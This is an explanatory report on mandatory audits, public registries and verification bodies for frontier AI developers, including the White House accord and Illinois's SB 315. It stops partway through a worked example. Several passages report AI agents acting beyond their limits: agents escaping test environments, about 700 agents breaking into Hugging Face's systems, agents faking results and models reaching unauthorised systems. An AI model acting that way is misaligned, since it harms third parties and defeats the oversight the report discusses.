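# Mandatory audits, public registries and verification bodies for AI systems

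## What audits, registries and verification bodies are

Governments can use mandatory audits, public registries and verification bodies to let outsiders check what AI companies say about the safety of their systems. Companies typically make these claims in a system card, a report that a developer publishes on a new model, its risks and the results of the tests the developer ran before release. To rely on the card, outsiders need to know that the developer ran those tests, ran them on the model it then released, and reported the results it got.

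The claims in a system card may well be true, but an outside reader mostly has to take the company's word for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside checks of the most advanced AI as of December 2025. It found that system cards often left out details of method, and that some mentioned outside testers without naming them. Most outside testers had only an ordinary user's access, so they could question the model but could not see the company's records of its own tests.

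An audit is a structured check of an organisation or system against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. A registry is an official list of systems, developers or auditors, in which entry is legally required or formally recorded. "Verification body" is a looser term that covers both organisations that check companies' claims and organisations that license the people who do the checking.

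### Holding a company to account

A definition from political science helps explain why a government would need more than one of these tools. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European officials in mind, but the actor can be an organisation, and the definition fits a company fairly well.

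Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly because he thought the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Publishing information does not meet his definition, since no one in particular has to examine it. For example, anyone can read a system card on a company's website, but no reader has a right to a reply.

Scholars disagree more about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who think an actor is held to account only if it could face consequences afterwards. The possibility is enough, and the consequence need not be a fine. A forum might block a decision, or the actor might suffer bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. Many national audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, and they leave it to parliament to put pressure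 on the minister.

Each of the three tools covers a different part of this relationship. A regulator can use a registry to find out which developers exist and what they run, which it needs to know before it can question anybody. In an audit, the auditor asks the questions and reaches a judgement. A verification body gives everyone else a reason to believe that judgement, either by checking that the auditor is competent and independent or by repeating some of the work. Consequences have to come from enforcement, usually by a regulator or a court. If an auditor finds a serious fault and nobody acts on the report, the developer is not held accountable.

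In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that promises independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim to have an independent board committee meet on compliance by the end of January. But the pledges remain voluntary, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. Under the same definition, the companies are the actors and the board committee is a forum of sorts. Even a self-imposed obligation can count for Bovens, who gives voluntary audits as an example. The accord is weak on consequences, because it is unclear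 what a company would face for a bad or late report. A legislature can make the obligation a legal one, as Illinois has for large AI developers.

### Five checks on the same model

People use "evaluation", "verification", "audit", "certification" and "accreditation" almost interchangeably, which causes much confusion. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose a developer states that its new model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. The company's published rules forbid release if the model complies with more than five.

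An evaluation is a test that measures what a model does. For example, someone might send a model a hundred requests it should refuse and count the refusals. If the model refuses 98, the count doesn't determine whether that is good enough.

Verification starts from the developer's claim. The checker looks for evidence that the test took place, that it used the version of the model now on sale, and that the reported count is correct. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this kind of work, uses "verification" for confirming that claims about past events are true, and "validation" for confirming that claims about an intended future use are plausible. A checker can therefore verify that a developer ran a test in March but, however good the evidence, can only validate the claim that a model will be safe in a hospital.

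An audit starts with criteria, which here would include the developer's five-failure rule and any requirements added by law or an industry standard. The auditor then gathers evidence, which may include the evaluation, the verified claim, records of the release decision and interviews with staff, and judges how far the company met the criteria. An audit is only as demanding as its criteria. If the rule had allowed fifty failures, the same model would have passed easily. Brundage and colleagues recognize that checking a trivial claim has little value, so they want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to the companies' own promises.

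Certification is a formal statement by an authorised, independent body that a model meets a standard. When the developer makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. A certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it if the model stops meeting the requirements.

Accreditation assesses the certifier or auditor rather than the model. An accreditation body examines a firm and states that it is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of check. The accreditation body does not examine the hundred requests itself, but its statement is a reason to trust the firm that did.

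*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes much the same distinction in the laws it compares, between tests that generate evidence about a model and checks on a claim, a claimant or an assessor. Other sources use the terms less consistently. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to cover the analysis of organisations as well as models. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for technical checks. It calls a combination of technical and process checks "assurance", partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

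It is also unclear how much of what people call auditing deserves the name. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of whole AI systems. More than half of the documents specified no role for an auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two thirds were concepts or proposals, so these gaps partly reflect how young the field is. Still, anyone who reads that a company "underwent an audit" still needs to know who conducted it and against what criteria.

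### Who does the checking

The standard classification divides examiners into first, second and third parties. The first party is the developer or whoever else provides the thing being examined. The second party is a customer or someone else with a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing being examined.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. The six American companies have promised to hire "external" auditors without that word specifying who controls the work, so those auditors could be either third parties or first parties.

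Government bodies are hard to classify under this scheme. ISO/IEC lists regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as an example of a second party, because they represent users. Writers on AI tend to be less strict. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count tests by the British and American government AI institutes as third-party assessment. From here on, "third party" means a checker that is neither the developer nor its customer, which is the distinction that matters for most purposes.

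Laws do not generally require independent assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions appear in both counts because they let companies choose between the two.

### The model, the system and the organisation

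An auditor also has to decide whether to examine the model, the deployed system or the organisation behind both. The model is the trained network, including its weights, the numbers that training produced. The deployed system is what people use, and it combines the model with its standing instructions, filters, memory and the software tools it can operate. An audit of the organisation can cover its staff, computers, security, other models and how it decides what to release.

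A favourable finding about a model may not carry over to the system built around it. A developer can change the product's behaviour without altering the weights, by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that chains many steps together. An unfavourable finding may not carry over either, since strong controls around a worrying model can keep the risk low.

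A sound system also doesn't imply a well-run company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from a part. A developer rarely has just one model. Besides the carefully built public product, it may have research versions, special builds for particular customers, and internal tools with far wider permissions than any customer gets. An auditor who looks only at the public product can describe it accurately and still give readers a false picture of the company. The company's security matters too, because thieves who copy the weights from a badly protected server can run the model without any of the filters the auditor assessed. At least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

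David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and blamed the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) explained that he was criticizing "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

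Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter, and an outsider cannot tell which is right by testing a model. The evidence would have to come from interviews, decision records and the history of launches that staff delayed or tried to delay. Judgements based on such evidence are harder to reproduce than test scores, and they require deeper access and more time. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, four grades that describe how much auditors have to take on trust.

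### What growing autonomy changes

All of this was already difficult with systems that answer a question and stop. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, for instance by running programs or sending messages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of engineering and deployment, namely how far a system can choose and carry out actions with little human intervention. Autonomy in this sense is unrelated to consciousness. In practice, more autonomy means longer tasks, more use of tools and less human review.

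*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes human oversight on a five-step scale. At the bottom, a person approves every action. At the second step, actions go ahead after a delay unless a person steps in. At the third, someone reads the collected logs once a day, and at the fourth, people see only the exceptions. At the top, nobody reviews individual actions. A business could run the same model at either end of the scale, so an audit of the model alone cannot establish how autonomous it will be in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) stresses that autonomy is also separate from capability, so even a mediocre agent can have very broad permissions.

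The trend is towards less human review of AI agents' actions. This is because people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The paper recommends placing human decisions at points chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action, and relaxing approval only for agents that have proved reliable.

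Outsiders find it harder to check a developer's claims about an agent than about a chatbot. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot similar requests and compare the answers. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its permissions and what it came across along the way, so an outsider needs the logs and often a copy of the working environment, both of which the developer holds. The developer also knows less about what happened. When no employee watched the agents, its account rests on automatic records and the agents' own reports, which are not always true. METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

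In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack when it disclosed the attack, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. METR's review later put the number of attacking agents at roughly 700, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the model in that test, because OpenAI had not released it.

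## Voluntary disclosure and the case for compulsion

There is a serious economic argument that governments need not force companies to disclose anything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it separately in 1981. If a seller could prove that its product is good but offers no proof, buyers will suspect the worst and pay less, so nearly every seller discloses. Economists call this result "unraveling" because the sellers with the best products disclose first, then those with the next best, and so on down.

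### How unraveling works

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and sellers can prove their quality for free. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average. A seller with quality 80 would do better to prove it, as would everyone else above 50. Once those sellers disclose, the average quality of those still silent is 25, so buyers offer them 25. Now every silent seller above 25 gains by disclosing. The offer keeps halving until every seller with quality above zero has a reason to disclose.

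Now suppose proof costs 10. If every seller below some quality t stays silent, buyers pay silent sellers t/2. A seller at t earns the same by proving quality or staying silent, so t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Sellers below 20 stay silent and receive 10 each. If quality means safety, the silent sellers are the least safe, and they are the ones a regulator most wants information about.

If prices are all that matter, there is a good argument for keeping disclosure voluntary. Buyers pay 10 for products that average 10, so the silent sellers are not overcharging on average. Forcing them all to produce proof would cost 10 each and would only move money from the worse sellers to the better ones. The argument fails if someone could act on the missing information, for instance a regulator who would block a product at 3 but allow one at 17.

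The result holds only if disclosure is cheap and the audience knows that the information exists, understands it and can check it. Inattention can reduce disclosure more than cost does. Suppose half of the buyers see nothing suspicious in silence and go on paying silent sellers 50, and a silent seller receives the average of what the two groups offer. The equation becomes t − 10 = t/4 + 25, and the threshold rises from 20 to about 47, so nearly half of all sellers stay silent.

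### How well AI safety claims fit the theory

Writing a safety report costs a large developer very little, and the main drawback is what the report might reveal. Details of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, accept this as a reason for some secrecy. This risk also makes silence hard to interpret, because a company that says nothing about its security may have poor security or may be protecting good security by withholding the details.

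A bigger problem is that outsiders often cannot check what AI developers disclose. In the models of Grossman and Milgrom, a seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because the audience can verify whatever the seller discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI developers publish plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot rule out that a model scored well because it was trained on the test questions.

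An audit could help with both problems. An auditor can examine a company's security in confidence and publish only the conclusion, so the company can prove its claim without revealing details that would help thieves.

Outsiders also need to know that there is something to disclose before they can hold a company's silence against it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either, because it never ran the test. If outsiders can't rule out that explanation for silence, a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to test.

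Wang and colleagues had two researchers separately judge whether companies had kept particular promises, using the same company documents. The researchers disagreed about a quarter of the time, largely because the promises were vague. An ordinary customer would probably find it even harder to tell whether a company had kept its promises.

Unraveling is also less likely to reveal risks to third parties, because it works through the price buyers will pay, and buyers pay for what affects them. A bank that buys a coding assistant cares whether the code works, but it has much less reason to care whether the developer's unreleased agents might break into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. No customer was paying for the model in that test, so there was no price for buyers to lower.

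### What companies did with their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined a year later. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024.

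The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also what sells them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The worst result was for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

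A zero here doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others and published nothing. A high score doesn't always mean that a company did anything, either. Half of the companies did well on the commitment to watermark audio and images mostly because they made no models that produce them. The scores also don't show whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway. But nearly half the time, researchers who looked for evidence that a promise had been kept found none. No official body was checking either, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

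The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader, with 100 indicators that range from training data to how people use the finished model. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Scores from the two years are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. The team also added new companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

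Scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, which shows that disclosure on this scale is possible, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a good one. Under full unraveling, they would have scored much higher. However, the three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the theory fairly well because business customers are better placed to ask questions and understand the answers.

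The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) tried to grade safety practices themselves. In July, seven experts assessed nine companies using public material and a survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and they also received the four lowest scores. The experts may have taken the missing responses as a sign of weak practices, or companies with weak practices may have preferred not to answer.

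Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, but that more than half now take part. However, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, so the grades are not neutral. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models like its own, whose customers can build the safety controls they need.

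The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems came close to specified dangers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

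In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy without the pledge to pause. Semafor reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By the end of May Anthropic had put three more revisions into effect. The company made all these changes publicly and gave reasons for the main one, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy. But anyone who had relied on the pledge had no way to hold the company to it.

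Companies can also be accused of breaking a promise that is still in force. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had skipped safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Under a purely voluntary policy, the company's interpretation of its own rule would settle the matter. But California's AI safety law prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance, so the group also accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

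### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government went back to voluntary promises in the autumn of 2026. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems they were not supposed to access. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text fits on one page. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

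Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, as well as models that hack into systems unprompted.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
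- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, though the accord leaves open who counts as independent.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, and it goes further than the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models but no outside audit of a company's controls. However, The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that the accord states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but called the accord only "a start", Basu reported. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

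The September text also included no deadlines. Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December to set some, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoted the resulting White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027.

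The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is a little odd because an auditor can't find violations of standards that haven't been written yet. The companies will also write these standards themselves, so each has a strong incentive to set ones it can meet. The auditors will then report to the board committee, so outsiders may learn the results only if the company chooses to publish them.

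After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that each promise specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it. They also suggested that every company publish a report after six months.

The accord could still lead to legislation. It contains a vague reference to turning the measures into law later, and a company that missed such a public deadline would give legislators a reason to do so.

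### Arguments against mandates, and the replies

The weak record of voluntary promises does not show that mandates would do better. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both very recent and that there is little evidence for comparing them. Much of the debate therefore rests on argument.

**Measurement is immature.** If nobody can yet measure safety well, a compulsory audit may give poor tests official authority. Some supporters of audits partly agree. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the institute AVERI to promote outside audits, and its staff are still working out what the standards should be. He also acknowledges a shortage of qualified auditors (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Few people know enough about both the technology and corporate governance, and AI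 developers can outbid audit firms for those who do.

Brundage proposes building mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety non-profits and universities, and starting before a disaster forces action. The work is also easier because much of an audit does not depend on new science. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a document required and what the company did, and a competent auditor could have investigated both.

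**Legislation may fix standards too early.** Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. A statute written around today's tests could require developers to keep running them long after they stop being useful. Trump's promise not to "stifle" AI is a broader version of this argument.

Legislators can avoid some of this by requiring a process and leaving the content open. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them write it themselves. GovAI describes voluntary policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But letting companies write their own criteria also allows them to lower those criteria.

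Audits have fixed costs, which burden the smallest companies most. Industry groups also worry about confidentiality. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, opposes the audits in a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, warned that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

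The bill's audits would apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes most entrepreneurs. If an audit cost $1 million, it would take less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, compared with 10% for a firm that earns $10 million. Large companies have trade secrets too, and an auditor could leak them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, thinks going without outside verifiers is the greater risk.

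Voluntary schemes can disadvantage small firms too. Nolan (2026) reported in August that smaller AI labs were unhappy about a voluntary federal testing framework because the government had met the industry's biggest companies and then kept the framework's rules private.

One objection to compulsion is that incumbents will capture the rules. OpenAI lobbied against California's law in 2025, then asked the state in August 2026 to make it stricter. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might partly be trying to prevent a catastrophe, but that tougher rules could also hinder its competitors and preserve its lead. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the rules are good, since a requirement can both protect the public and suit a large company. Revenue thresholds also limit the damage to newcomers.

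Voluntary arrangements are open to capture too. Under the White House accord, six of the largest AI companies will meet regularly to set safety standards for themselves. A company that wants weak oversight may also prefer a mild federal mandate to a patchwork of strict state ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project opposes the Obernolte–Trahan bill on roughly these grounds. The bill would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which Haworth says replaces "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

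One view is that market pressure will make compulsion unnecessary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". If that is right, developers already have a commercial reason to let outsiders check their work. Brundage also expects pressure from business customers, insurers and investors, although he doesn't rule out regulation. Companies that sell to businesses have high transparency scores, which gives this view some support.

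Markets mainly discipline companies for harm to the people who pay them. Basu reported that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. An investor can believe both statements and still buy the shares, because most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on other people. Wan and colleagues likewise do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where it is worst.

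AI companies have supplied one of the better arguments for compulsion. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because its competitors had made no equivalent sacrifice. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. A legal duty covering every large developer would remove much of the excuse that competitors are not doing the same, though it would not apply to competitors abroad. Companies would also have less reason to resist a shared audit requirement, since audits demand much less of them than a pause.

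A mandate still needs someone to enforce it. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would impose a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, but J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen says the bill is "just words on paper" without federal staff to pursue violations.

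## How a mandatory audit of an AI developer works

Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while NetChoice and two other technology trade groups opposed it. The audits don't begin until 2028, so the statute is for now the best guide to how one would work.

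### Which companies need an audit

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later training counts towards the total, so a model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and refined with another 0.3 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold.

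The revenue test covers the whole group, so a company can't avoid the audit by moving its AI lab into a small subsidiary. But investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions and sells almost nothing doesn't have to be audited, however powerful its model is.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing details for a public list, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. Companies that become large developers after that have 90 days before the duty applies to them. For example, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and needs an auditor from 1 April.

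The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't specify what period the audit covers. The first reports could therefore appear well after January 2028.

A developer can also satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as a substitute. The substitute must require independent audits at least as strict as the Illinois ones. The voluntary White House accord probably wouldn't qualify.

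### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which is mainly about the developer's frontier AI framework, meaning its published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The audit would not cover a biased hiring tool, for example. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

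The auditor has to answer roughly three questions:

- **Does the framework cover everything it should?** It must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the response to incidents.
- **Did the developer follow it?** The act requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as publish it.
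- **Did the developer meet the other duties in Section 10?** It must review the framework every year, publish a transparency report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of models. It must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

One of the ten topics is the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The audit can therefore cover unreleased models, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, if the framework contains rules that apply to them.

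The audit covers the developer's duties under Section 10 of the act, but published summaries describe its scope differently. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the developer's own framework, which leaves out the other duties in Section 10. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general. This is too broad, because the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15 and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20.

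The gap matters most for incident reporting. An auditor who discovered that a developer had failed to report an incident to the state would have to mention this in the audit report only if the failure also violated the framework or another rule in Section 10. Yet a federal law can replace the Illinois act only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

### Hiring the auditor and providing access

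The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in outside specialists could qualify.

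Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditing, frontier AI safety auditing has no settled body of standards, and the act doesn't appoint anyone to write one. The trade groups argued that the requirement was premature for this reason, and because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. The center suggests that the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act, could publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

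The trade groups are right that standards are missing, but to check whether a developer ran a required test before a release, an auditor mainly needs dated records and a sensible way to sample them.

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and requiring confidentiality. These precautions are reasonable for documents that could help someone steal a model, but they slow the audit, and an auditor who couldn't keep copies may struggle to defend a disputed finding. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or fresh tests of the model, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on either.

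### "Substantially complied" and "material deviations"

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any "material deviations", and recommend improvements. It also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. An auditor might ask whether the head of safety could delay a launch. The report lists who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, the methods they used and the kind of information they saw. The lead auditor signs it.

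The act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". To lawyers, substantial compliance usually means meeting the essentials of a requirement despite minor defects. Auditors usually call a fault material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the report.

Some deviations are easy to judge. If a developer has 30 days to publish a change to its framework and takes 32, the delay is probably immaterial. If it releases a model without a required test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, the deviation is almost certainly material. The judgment is harder if the developer ran that test two days after the release and the model passed. One auditor might consider the delay harmless, while another might point out that the test was supposed to inform the decision to release. Under the act, the auditor decides whether such a deviation is material.

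It is also unclear how substantial compliance relates to material deviation. Levi and colleagues say the report must explain deviations if the developer has not substantially complied. But the statute lists the compliance finding and the explanation of deviations separately, so an auditor could find substantial compliance overall and still describe a material deviation. Someone who reads only the overall finding could miss that deviation.

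An earlier draft would have required fuller audit reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance". Eight days later the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed a rewrite that introduced the two vaguer phrases and delayed the first audits from 2027 to 2028. But it also added the rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and required auditors to disclose their methods.

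One argument for leaving trivial faults out of the report is that a long list of late forms can hide a serious one. But readers may then not learn about a run of small lapses, which could be an early sign of a careless company. The developer can still face a civil penalty for any failure to comply with its framework, even one too small to appear in the report.

### Who receives the full report

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

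Law firms describe the state's copy of the audit report differently. Levi and colleagues write that the developer sends the state a redacted copy. Cooley, another law firm, writes that the developer must publish a redacted version and provide "the audit report" to the state, which a reader could easily take to mean the full one. The statute requires the developer to "transmit a copy of the redacted report" to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The audit clause is identical in the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's official text after the Senate vote, so a late change doesn't explain the difference between the two descriptions.

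Officials can also ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. So a request may produce little that officials don't already have. The right to ask was more useful in the draft of 11 May, which let officials who asked see everything except what federal law required the developer to withhold.

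The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This rule is in Section 10, so the next year's auditor could check whether the redactions were justified. The attorney general might also obtain the full report in a lawsuit. The act seems to allow for something like this, because it exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

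### Keeping the rules and having good rules

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, show what this kind of audit can miss. Each released four models last year.

Alder's framework requires six tests on the exact version of each model that Alder will release, which came to 24 tests for the year's four models. Alder ran 23. Shortly before the fourth launch, its engineers retrained the model slightly, and they didn't repeat the biological weapons test because the earlier version had scored far below the danger threshold.

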